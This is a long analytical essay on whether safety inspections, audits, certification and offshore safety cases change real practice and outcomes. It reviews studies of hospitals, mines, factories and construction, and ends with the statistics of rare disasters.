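The inspectors began every visit with the same questions. They asked managers how they could tell their organisation was under control, how they kept it under control, which parts of their system served that purpose and whether they ran internal audits. They also asked how each organisation handled legal requirements, screened employees, encouraged staff to report incidents and looked for risks before anything went wrong. Managers were used to discussing their results but not the systems behind them.

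The inspectors most often saw separate systems that nobody had joined together. The elderly-care organisation, for example, had worked on finance, quality of care, accreditation and fire safety one after another, and was still trying to get a complete picture. Most of the organisations also made plans and acted on them but did not check whether the actions had worked or correct those that had not. The directors of one mental-health organisation had ambitious plans for good care, but nobody checked whether staff carried them out. Accounts from the top of an organisation sometimes differed from those on the wards.

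Some mismatches between paper and practice were not dangerous. Staff at one of the mental-health organisations knew how to deal with an aggressive patient but didn't know where to find the written protocol. They had trained for such incidents and reviewed each one afterwards. If an inspector had insisted that they consult the document, their practice would have matched the paper, but they might have responded more slowly during an incident.

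The researchers returned during the year after the project, interviewed directors and quality managers, and sat in on meetings. All six organisations had changed their management systems. The study describes the most activity at the elderly-care organisation, which set up a safety steering group, had each department score its risks from 1 to 5, and visited the hospital with the best rating to see how its electronic system worked. At one steering group meeting, a manager explained the purpose of checking with the example of out-of-date food in a refrigerator. If an audit finds such food, management should act, and if the next audit finds it again, the action did not work.

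De Bree and Stoopendaal take these changes as signs that inspection stimulated recoupling of all three links in their chain from goals to outcomes, but some of their examples can't support that. On the day of the inspection, for instance, managers described one hospital's risk analysis and a mental-health organisation's decision to analyse risks separately at each site, so that work had begun before the inspectors could have prompted it.

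The study also does not report measuring patient outcomes before and after the visits. It uses "recoupling of practice and outcome" to describe changes in how staff discuss and look for risks, which may well prevent injuries. For example, a hospital director said that employees had begun to ask what could go wrong in their own areas.

The six organisations were willing participants, and de Bree and Stoopendaal describe them as fast learners. De Bree advised the inspectorate on the method, and both researchers took part in the inspections, so they were judging a project they had helped to shape. The pilot included no uninspected organisations for comparison. It shows that a day of good questions can be followed by a year of work on management systems in organisations that wanted to improve. The researchers warn that old habits may return once the inspectors lose interest.

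### Performing for the inspector

People under scrutiny can also follow policy only while somebody is watching. In *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, Duncan and Everitt (2022) examined how American school principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. The evaluations caused stress, and principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" and sometimes helped them do it. Teachers taught as district policy prescribed during the formal observation and differently on other days.

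Duncan and Everitt call this instantiated recoupling, because policy and practice match for one instance. The principal's role is the troubling part for a regulator. The principal in Hallett's school passed outside pressure on to teachers, whereas these principals shielded teachers from it for humane reasons. The evaluation form would look much the same in either school. A study by Diamond, which de Bree and Stoopendaal mention briefly, likewise found that teachers held to account may game the system instead of changing how they teach.

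Large companies have the same difficulty with their own sites. Gunningham and Sinclair (2011), in *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast*, compared five coal mines owned by one Australian company. For five years, head office had imposed the same safety standards, management system, audits and incident database on all of them. The researchers interviewed 62 managers and workers at the mines and six people at corporate level. They also combined each mine's injury rates and audit results into a score, giving recent years more weight. Lower scores meant better safety, and they ranged from 51 per cent at the best mine to 98 per cent at the worst.

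The company required managers to carry out a minimum number of "safety observations" each month, and its database listed safety tasks to complete. At the two best mines, senior managers asked about overdue tasks in weekly meetings. At the two mines with the weakest record on these duties, managers mostly skipped the observations and tasks piled up. Middle managers there admitted that they did not act on audit recommendations and were "going through the motions" when they gave safety briefings.

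Each of the three weaker mines lagged for its own reasons. One was remote and had a high turnover of managers. At another, managers had kept cutting coal during a strike about four years earlier, and workers still resented it. Workers at the third expected it to close and saw little point in learning new methods. Mistrust was common to all three. Workers were reluctant to report near misses because they feared blame, and some thought that safety procedures existed to protect managers. Managers at the mines suspected head office of using the safety programme to monitor them.

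This lip service at the weaker mines was mainly a gap between policy and practice, although it resembles means-ends decoupling because it produced a good deal of paperwork with little effect. The test used earlier was whether the workplace would have been safer if staff had carried out the procedure properly, and evidence from the two best mines suggests that it would. Five years of pressure from head office had not closed the gap.

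### Observed and proposed conditions

Where recoupling happened, somebody with power over daily work usually followed up. At the two best mines, managers stopped production to deal with safety problems, at considerable cost, and told workers who reported a hazard what they had done about it. Workers there said they believed management was committed to safety. Both mines had been among the company's worst until management closed them, made the workforce redundant and reopened them with selected staff, so it is hard to separate the effect of good management from the effect of choosing agreeable workers. Excluding the union does not seem to have been necessary, because one of the two mines had confronted its union while the other met regularly with its own.

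Practice at the toy factories improved alongside more frequent audits, similar demands from many buyers, and heavier penalties for deceit than for an admitted breach. The new labour law and the shortage of workers came at the same time, so the study cannot show that any one of the three pressures was essential.

The evidence that trust between an organisation and its overseers helps is weaker. Egels-Zandén proposes it as a cause of recoupling but had little material on how relations between the buyers and the four factories developed. The argument rests largely on the fall in the number of Chinese toy factories, from about 10,000 in 2004 to between 3,500 and 4,000 in 2009, which probably left the survivors with closer ties to their customers. The complaints about fines and falling prices suggest that trust was not especially high. The evidence from the mines is better, but it concerns trust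 between workers and their own managers, and that trust may be partly a result of managers dealing with hazards.

De Bree and Stoopendaal suggest that informal, voluntary supervision suits recoupling better than enforcement, because organisations that improve only under orders may comply only superficially. Their pilot had no compulsory version for comparison. The toy factories and the employers Kelly and Dobbin studied moved from ceremonial compliance towards real practice under heavier pressure, so coercion can work. Neither case shows what would happen if the pressure stopped. At the four factories, Egels-Zandén found few if any signs that managers, new staff or workers had internalised the codes, which suggests that the improvements still depended on the buyers.

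Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that a receptive safety culture seems necessary, but not sufficient, for a corporate safety system to succeed. Their evidence comes from five mines, which is a small basis for calling culture necessary. They also define culture to include whether managers carry out observations and use the database, so they come close to saying that the system succeeded because people used it.

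### Does one gap replace the other?

Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to spread as scrutiny increased. Some readers go further and expect that whenever pressure closes the gap between policy and practice, a gap between means and ends replaces it. This could happen because the procedure was never useful and carrying it out only reveals that. Or the pressure may itself make the procedure worse, as Wijen argues, by favouring uniform rules that are easy to check. A researcher testing either explanation would have to measure both the practice and how far the goal was met, before and after the pressure began.

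The toy factories come closest to such a test, and most of their results count against the claim. The wage standard is nearly the same as the goal. A worker who receives the legal minimum has received what the code promised, so compliance leaves little room for a second gap. Workers told interviewers that the minimum was hard to live on, but that is a criticism of what the code promised.

Health and safety training fits the claim better. None of the four factories met this standard in 2004 and all four did in 2009, yet Egels-Zandén found that some workers wore protective equipment only during audits, so the training did not bring all the protection it was meant to. Nothing suggests that it made work more dangerous, so compliance seems to have exposed a weak procedure. Pressure may have done harm at the factory that let workers take piecework home, since auditors cannot easily see hours worked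 in a dormitory at night, but the study does not establish that the audits caused this practice.

The mines that carried out the company's procedures had better safety scores than those that did not, the opposite of what replacement would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the scores included audit results, which depend partly on whether a mine follows procedures. Injury rates are a more independent measure, but they mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls, so five years of them are little help in judging whether a mine would survive an explosion. The Dutch pilot cannot settle the matter because it did not measure what happened to patients.

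So the evidence does not support replacement as a general rule. When pressure makes an organisation carry out a policy, the result depends on how good the policy was and how closely the demand matches the intended outcome. Research by Dobbin and colleagues, which Egels-Zandén cites, also suggests that general guidelines tend to stay on paper, demands for new procedures partly change practice, and demands aimed directly at results change it most. A buyer can demand a wage and check that workers receive it, but a regulator has no comparable way to check whether an operator has prevented a rare explosion. The regulator has to demand procedures instead, and a means-ends gap can most easily persist under that kind of demand.

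## Does inspection improve outcomes or only conformity?

Several research teams have counted injuries or deaths at organisations that an inspector visited, an auditor certified or a ministry told to follow a safety procedure. Their results can help separate explanations that would produce similar paperwork. If inspection makes an organisation carry out a useful policy, harm should fall and stay lower after the inspector leaves. If staff behave better only around the time of the inspection, harm should soon return to its old level. If certified firms were already safer before certification, the certificate has mostly identified safe firms. If records show full compliance but harm doesn't change, either the procedure does little or the records are wrong.

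### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator randomly selects some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. Random selection matters because many inspections follow an accident, and a firm that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (interval 8 to 51 per cent). The study found no evidence that inspections reduced firms' employment, sales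 or chances of survival.

The study is less of a randomised trial than its title suggests. According to the US Department of Labor's review, published under the same title, the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as "moderate". It also noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

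Recoupling of policy and practice is the most plausible explanation. The study used annual workers' compensation claims, so a few careful days around the visit could hardly have produced the result. Employers might have discouraged workers from claiming, but costs fell by more than the number of claims, which suggests that serious injuries, the hardest to conceal, also declined. Recoupling is still an inference, because the study measured injuries and not what firms did differently.

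A second Californian study, by the non-profit research organisation RAND, looked at the state's requirement that employers have a written safety programme. It found that the requirement had real but fairly small effects on safety. According to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2*, lead author John Mendeloff thought the main reason was that inspectors often only read the employer's document. When inspectors went further and found that an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates at those businesses fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5 per cent of inspections, and in another 20 per cent they cited only other breaches of the rule.

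Some of that fall may be recovery from a bad year, since inspectors did not choose these firms at random. But the pattern is what one would expect if many employers had the programme only on paper and did not carry it out until somebody checked their practice.

### Inspections elsewhere

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies of inspections and injuries, including the one by Levine and colleagues. Inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury (interval 3 to 43 per cent). Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what any one inspectorate can expect. In the two newest studies, the reduction was 11 per cent, close to the Californian figure.

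The evidence that inspection reduces injuries is stronger than the evidence that it increases conformity. Schubert and colleagues could pool only five studies of whether firms obeyed the rules after inspection, which suggested a 32 per cent lower risk of non-compliance, with an interval from a 55 per cent reduction to a 1 per cent increase. One American study in the review found that companies caught breaking the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states. Another found that inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. Recoupling can apparently be limited to one site or state, and a head office may not spread what one site has learned.

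De Bree and Stoopendaal suggested that voluntary supervision suits recoupling better than enforcement does. The studies that Schubert and colleagues reviewed only partly support this. Adding a consultation for managers helped, but high penalties generally worked better than low ones, and inspections that ended in formal orders worked better than those that did not.

In 2024, McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues reported that inspections in the Canadian province of Alberta generally did not reduce injury claims at construction, manufacturing and transport firms. Claims did fall by 28 per cent in the second year at transport firms inspected more than once. In construction, claims rose by 12 per cent in the first year relative to uninspected firms, which could mean more injuries or more willingness to report them. McLeod and colleagues think that inspection alone may not be enough to change how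 firms comply or manage hazards. If so, firms were still not carrying out the policy. Claims data cannot show whether this was the case or whether firms made changes that did not work.

### Deaths while the inspectors are in the building

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether patients admitted during an inspection were more likely to survive. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, they used admissions from 2008 to 2012 at 1,984 hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

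Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. That is about one death fewer for every 550 admissions. The difference was largest at major teaching hospitals, where the rate was 5.93 per cent in inspection weeks and 6.41 per cent otherwise. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated the gap at these hospitals to be 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual during inspections, so they do not seem to have lowered the death rate by turning people away.

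Brief good behaviour under observation fits this result best. A lasting improvement would have carried over into the three weeks after the visit and narrowed the gap. The design could not detect a slow benefit from accreditation, though, because a hospital that improved over several years would have had fewer deaths in all seven weeks.

Fewer patients died, so the behaviour was not just for show. But the researchers could not link the drop in deaths to the things surveyors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that they thought clinicians were simply more vigilant when they knew somebody was watching. If they are right, the visits saved lives for reasons that had little to do with the accreditation requirements, and a hospital could meet every requirement all year without getting the same benefit.

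In *Effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care*, Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2018) followed a Dutch university hospital for longer. The hospital's own staff audited eight departments, each of which wrote an improvement plan, and the researchers compared the three months before the audit with the situation 15 months after it. Doctors who reviewed 870 patient records found that the share of patients harmed by their care fell from 36.1 to 31.3 per cent, and preventable harm from 5.5 to 3.6 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, and death rates did not change. On unannounced ward rounds, observers found safer handling of medicines and better protection of information, but no improvement in several other practices, such as checking patients' identity.

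The audit seems to have recoupled policy and practice in a few respects, but its effect on patients is unknown. The researchers planned a sample large enough to measure harm to within about 7 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a true fall of 5 points. Even the improvement on the wards may be partly a result of timing, because the researchers took their second measurements at 15 months, just when the audit team was due to return.

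### The surgical checklist

A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist reported that, after teams began using it, complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of operations and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist.

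Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the checklist's introduction as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period before the hospital adopted the checklist with one that began three months after. The two periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 operations.

| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
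|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 1.94% | 1.78% |
| Emergency department visit within 30 days | 10.44% | 10.55% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.11% | 3.14% |
| Length of stay | 5.11 days | 5.07 days |

Only the changes in length of stay and in returns to the operating room were statistically significant, and Urbach and colleagues considered the reduction in stay too small to matter. Two rare problems, deep vein blood clots and the need for a ventilator, became slightly more common. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more, though chance could partly explain this variation.

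The checklist may still have had some effect. The odds of death were 9 per cent lower after its introduction, with an interval from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. That estimate is about the size of the injury reduction in California, but Urbach and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance. They could rule out an effect as large as the 43 per cent reduction in deaths found in pooled results from three earlier before-and-after studies.

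Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but the researchers could detect little benefit to patients. If the reports were accurate, this looks like means-ends decoupling. However, the hospitals supplied the figures themselves, typically through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who noted whether the team had completed the list. In an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health replied that such reports were not believable. If teams ticked boxes without doing the checks, Ontario's problem was policy-practice decoupling, as with the technician who signs for a pump test without starting the pump.

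Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77 per cent for those patients and did not fall for the rest. A checklist seems unlikely to have caused so large a reduction. Teams probably skip the list more often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues also suspect that selection explains much of the difference.

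Some of the Ontario evidence counts against Leape's explanation. If reluctant hospitals were faking compliance, early adopters of the checklist, which were presumably more enthusiastic, should have done better than hospitals that waited for the mandate, but they did not. Nearly all the hospitals also ran some educational programme when they introduced the checklist. However, the ministry required no formal team training, and most of the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with training or with a wider set of checks. The large benefits may also have come partly from the research itself, because staff who know they are being studied tend to work more carefully.

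The Ontario results are consistent with teams not doing the checks, or with teams doing them without reducing deaths. To find out which, researchers would have to watch whether teams do the checks in the operating room, then compare deaths among similar patients. The ministry's compliance figure cannot settle this, because a hospital would report 98 per cent in both cases.

### Certified safety management systems

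OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for safety management systems and the basis of its successor, ISO 45001. To be certified, a firm had to put certain processes and procedures in place, but it did not have to reach any particular injury rate. Certified firms are therefore a good place to look for faithful compliance without benefit.

Selection explains the Danish results well. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones that had no certificate. Two years before certification, the certified workplaces already had a 14 per cent lower risk of severe accidents, with an interval from 2 to 24 per cent. Three years after certification the difference was practically the same, at 15 per cent, so nothing suggests that they became safer once they had the certificate. Either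 safer workplaces sought it, or workplaces improved while preparing for it.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and government injury data. They too found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries. But when they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time, they estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, which is evidence of real improvement on top of selection. The American study counted all recorded cases, whereas the Danish result above concerns severe accidents, but the Danish researchers also found no decline when they counted all reportable accidents.

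Results from Ontario fall between these. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, evaluated the Certificate of Recognition, which relies on audits. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 28 per cent more at certified firms than at similar uncertified ones (interval 16 to 37 per cent), but injuries that required no time off did not fall. The benefit appeared only in construction, where unmeasured differences between firms may account for some of it.

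The split between the two kinds of injury may mean that firms changed how they handled claims. An employer can keep an injured worker on light duties, which turns a lost-time injury into a lesser one without making anybody safer. If that were the whole explanation, lesser injuries should have increased. They did not, although a modest increase could go unnoticed if lesser injuries were much more common to begin with. "High-impact" injuries also fell by 20 per cent, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

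Ontario's workers' compensation board launched another programme in November 2019, which pays firms rebates for completing safety topics. In *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) matched each of 1,680 participating firms with a firm that never joined. They found no clear effect on lost-time injuries overall. When they excluded COVID-19 claims, injuries fell by 9 per cent more among the first group to enrol than among their matches (interval 0 to 16), and by 11 per cent more among the second group (2 to 18). The difference was largest for manufacturers, at 19 per cent, while healthcare and construction firms showed no clear benefit. The researchers warn that firms that volunteer may already care more about safety, and that some of the fall may again reflect claim handling.

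Excluding COVID-19 was reasonable, because nobody had designed the programme for a pandemic. The programme added pandemic topics in 2020, yet when COVID-19 was included, the early participants had, if anything, more lost-time claims in the first year than their matches (23 per cent more, with an interval from 0 to 52). This matters for safety cases, because a management system may work reasonably well on familiar injuries but give little protection against a hazard that its designers did not foresee.

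### Rare disasters

All of these studies depend on harm being common. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9 per cent change because workers in dangerous industries are injured every year, and Barnett and colleagues could detect a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point because thousands of elderly patients die in hospital. Explosions on oil platforms are too rare to study this way.

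Suppose a platform has a major explosion once every 1,000 years on average, and a regulator inspects 100 platforms for ten years. If the inspections have no effect, the chance of no explosion in that decade is 37 per cent. If they halve the risk, the chance is 61 per cent. A decade with no explosion, or with one, is therefore only weak evidence of whether the inspections work.

Results for common injuries carry over to disasters only where the two have the same causes. A manager who promptly repairs faults that workers report probably prevents both falls and gas leaks. The vigilance that seems to have helped hospital patients might also help a crew notice an unusual smell. But vigilance will not correct a safety case that underestimates how far a fire can spread, and injury rates will not reveal the error. Firms may even do harm by concentrating on the injuries that regulators count. If a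 company moved its engineers from checking fire-water nozzles to preventing falls, every method described here would record an improvement.

The studies also tested a different kind of requirement from those in a safety case. A rule that a firm must put a guard on a saw is based on many past injuries, so compliance is likely to help. The controls in a safety case are for events that may never have happened on the platform, so passing an adherence review is weaker evidence of safety. Gas leaks are more similar to explosions than falls are, and they happen often enough to count, so offshore leak records are a better measure of safety, though still an indirect one.

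## Why can a carefully prepared safety case leave the risk unchanged?

Offshore leak records may show that a platform is more dangerous than its operator believes, but not why competent engineers missed the danger in its safety case or why a regulator accepted it. Safety researchers have proposed several explanations, none of which assumes that anyone lied. Most of their studies concern safety documents in general, such as plans, risk assessments and audit reports, so they apply to safety cases only by analogy.

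### Documents that let work begin

Organisations often need a safety document before they can start work. A client may require a safety plan before a builder opens a site, and a platform operator may need an accepted safety case before it produces any oil. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call such a document an enabling device. It lets work begin whether or not anybody has managed the risk.

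Requiring an operator to show that its fire-water system works before it starts production gives it a strong reason to install a good one. But a convincing document can also get the operator permission, so it may leave a hazard in place when writing the document is cheaper than removing the hazard.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe four things that happen when such documents become mainly symbolic. Their contents become more speculative than functional. Assumptions look more real because people can see them on a page. Writing about a problem satisfies the need to deal with it without solving it. Managers start to manage the document instead of the problem. Suppose an engineer on the platform guesses in an early draft that water will reach the compressors within 30 seconds. Once the guess is in a numbered table, colleagues copy it into the evacuation plan and reviewers ask whether the table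 is up to date, although nobody has measured how long the water takes.

In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, a podcast interview with Kell, Hutchinson discussed the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine's ventilation plan supposedly followed the best Australian standards and listed sensible controls. The plan could not work in practice, but it gave managers a reason to worry less about gas. Hutchinson traces the idea to the sociologist Lee Clarke, who called plans with almost no practical use "fantasy documents" and took his examples from large oil spills and nuclear plants.

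Pike River shows that a mine can have a plausible plan and a deadly hazard at the same time. It is weaker evidence that the plan made matters worse, since managers might have been just as relaxed without one. Hutchinson's description also doesn't settle whether the gap was between policy and practice, meaning the mine never carried out the plan's controls, or between means and ends, meaning it carried them out and gas still built up. The 2022 paper is theoretical, so it offers no estimate of how often enabling devices become disconnected from the risk.

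### Setting out to show that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and have to support it, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a belief and discount evidence against it. For example, a team that has to show that the fire-water system works will probably collect the pump records, but it would be more likely to look inside the pipes if it had to explain how the compressors could burn anyway. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the people who prepared its safety case had similarly assumed the aircraft was safe.

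Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism. Their concession carries some weight because they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the theory of safety cases. They reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the claim that teams always write safety cases at the end of development. British defence projects, for example, must start theirs at the concept stage.

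Drafting the safety case early partly protects against bias, because a doubt raised before the pipes are on order can change the design, while the same doubt a week before production will meet strong resistance. But starting early doesn't change what the team is trying to prove, and a team that has argued for a design for five years may be more attached to it than a team that has just arrived.

Another defence is to make the people who write a safety case record arguments, called defeaters, against their own claims. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. Drawing on 46 papers and their own experience, Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters and designed a standard card to meet them. The card records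 who raised the challenge, what prompted it, where it applies, why it matters and how the team responded, including any risk that remains. It also preserves rejected challenges so that a later reviewer can reopen them.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems and left user studies for future work, so nobody yet knows whether filling in the cards helps a team find more faults. A team could also list only the defeaters it can easily answer. Gohar and colleagues warn that teams can game audits and project false confidence when they don't explain how they found and resolved defeaters. They propose better documentation, but if completing the cards becomes a condition of approval, the problem of the enabling device returns.

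Independent challenge is the oldest of the defences, and it depends on the challenger's skill and starting point. Habli and colleagues cite earlier work on the imbalance in skills between those who develop safety cases and those who assess them. An assessor who starts with the finished argument will find it easier to check each step than to notice a hazard that nobody wrote down. An assessor who lists the ways the platform could burn before reading the safety case is more likely to notice the omission.

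Confirmation bias also affects firms that have to show they meet a prescriptive standard, since they too want to pass and will look first for the records that help. Leveson adds that a safety case gives its authors more freedom to choose the argument, and so leaves more room for the bias. How much this matters could be tested fairly cheaply. Researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, ask one group of engineers to confirm that the system is safe and another to show that it isn't, and count the faults each group finds.

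### Audits that correct the paperwork

After the regulator accepts a safety case, auditors have another chance to find what its authors missed. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions, the changes organisations must make after an audit. They found only a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety, according to The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research. Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, cites the paper, among others, for one explanation: when auditors use generic criteria that don't match a firm's risks, the corrective actions may not address its real problems.

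On the fire-water platform, an auditor might find that the pump-test form had gone unsigned for two months. The operator could complete the corrective action in a day by reminding technicians to sign. That would correct the fault the auditor found, but the nozzles would still be blocked.

Correcting a document can still prevent harm. If a maintenance procedure omits closing a gas valve, adding that step may save a life without any change to the equipment. A weak link between audits and physical improvements therefore doesn't prove that audits achieve nothing. A study of corrective actions also tracks what follows from an audit on paper and doesn't measure whether injuries fall. Some of the certified firms in Ontario and the United States had fewer injuries under regimes that rely on audits.

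Auditors seem to know about the problem. Hutchinson told Kell that the auditors in his latest study spoke at length about sites that were made to look good for the day of the audit. They sometimes had to accept that a firm technically had what they had asked for, even though they knew something was wrong. Kell used to run a construction company, and when he visited one of his sites, staff proudly showed him their folders of safety paperwork while the edge of a raised deck outside the window had no handrail.

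The same three researchers approached the subject from the other end in a second paper. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, read 44 reports on major accidents and collected the investigators' statements about what audits could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
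- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards, either because they concentrated on paperwork or because they missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". It may be worse than having no audit, because a manager who has just received praise has less reason to check for problems.

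All 44 organisations had suffered a major accident, and the investigators knew what had gone wrong before they judged the audits. The same failures may be just as common where no accident has happened. Hutchinson implied this when he told Kell that the warning signs found after disasters are present every day for years beforehand. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), Andrew Rae, a co-author of both audit papers, had written with Provan and Aboelssaad that accidents are the most interesting and least useful things for safety researchers to study, because investigators have already filtered and interpreted the evidence. The accident reports are a good source for what investigators expect of an audit, but they cannot show how often audits fail or how many accidents a better audit would prevent.

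The usual reply is that auditors should examine the work as well as the documents. Wassenaar, again drawing on *Audit masquerade*, recommends that they observe jobs, interview workers and compare what they find with the written procedures. Gelderen (2017) offers some support from hospitals, where boards regarded internal audits as effective, and interviews and site visits allowed auditors to pick up "soft signals" such as poor communication or an unsafe culture. But the boards also complained that the written audit reports left these signals out. The study also records the boards' opinions of the audits, which don't show whether patients came to less harm. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked on the podcast whether audits improve the safety of work.

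### Safety work that accumulates

Organisations may add a procedure after every audit or accident and for every new client, but they seldom remove one. In 2018, Rae and several colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer, such as filling in a form that nobody reads. In 2019, Rae and David Provan distinguished "safety work", which manages and demonstrates safety, from "the safety of work", which is the prevention of harm in daily operations. In these terms, clutter is safety work that does not contribute to the safety of work.

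Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people in Australian construction: nine from contractors, and the rest from clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. Their accounts show how clutter grows without anyone intending it. A union representative complained that statements describing how to do a job safely ran to 32 pages and that it was hard to remember anything after the first few. An employers' representative described statements of 60 to 90 pages. Firms knew that nobody read them, so they had introduced short risk-assessment cards for the same purpose, but kept the long statements too.

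Another company fitted its vehicles with trackers that showed where every driver was, but still made drivers fill in a form about their journey. A contractor reported dealing with four or five external auditors in twelve months, each with a different opinion of what the safety system should contain. The firm kept rewriting the system to satisfy them.

A safety case can grow in the same way, and British offshore safety cases have become longer over time. An assessor asks a question, the operator adds three pages in reply, and the operator keeps those pages in the next edition because removing them might raise the question again. Each addition may be sensible, but together they make it harder to find the few controls that keep a gas leak from causing an explosion. They also take up time that engineers could spend checking those controls.

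Lim and colleagues point out that construction employed 9 per cent of Australian workers in 2023 but accounted for 23 per cent of deaths at work, despite its extensive safety systems. The difference mostly shows that construction is dangerous. Without knowing how many people would have died under a lighter system, one can't tell whether the paperwork failed or prevented more deaths.

Their interviews also record opinions about which activities are useless, and people in different jobs dislike a procedure for different reasons. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove supposed clutter, and warn that firms might remove something protective. For example, an engineer who discovers that the monthly pump test doesn't check the nozzles might scrap it as clutter, and the crew would then not notice when the pump failed too.

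It is still fair to ask regulators what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of influencing frontline work. Provan and Rae (2020) put this question to Australian inspectors in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* The Californian research on written safety programmes suggests part of an answer, since injuries fell most where inspectors went beyond the document and found failures in practice.

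### Why accidents rarely reveal the error

If an operator's safety case underestimates the risk of a rare disaster, experience is too slow to correct it. Suppose the operator claims that its platform will have one catastrophe in 10,000 years, but the true rate is ten times as high, at one in 1,000 years.

Under the true rate, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999, and the chance of ten such years is 0.999^10, or about 0.990. Under the claimed rate, the chances are 0.9999 for one year and about 0.999 for ten. Running 200 similar installations for ten years gives 2,000 installation-years, so the chance of no catastrophe at any of them is 0.999^2,000 under the true rate and 0.9999^2,000 under the claimed rate.

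| Record over ten years | Chance if the claim is right | Chance if the true rate is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| One installation, no catastrophe | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 200 installations, no catastrophe | 82% | 14% |
| 200 installations, exactly one catastrophe | 16% | 27% |
| 200 installations, two or more catastrophes | 2% | 59% |

A single installation's record is almost useless for telling which rate is right. A reviewer who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would put the chance that the claim was right at 50.2 per cent after ten years without a catastrophe. The platform would have to run for about 3,300 years without one before its record favoured the claim by 20 to 1. Even at the higher rate, an engineer who worked there for 40 years would have a 96 per cent chance of never seeing a catastrophe, and might reasonably retire believing that the safety case was right.

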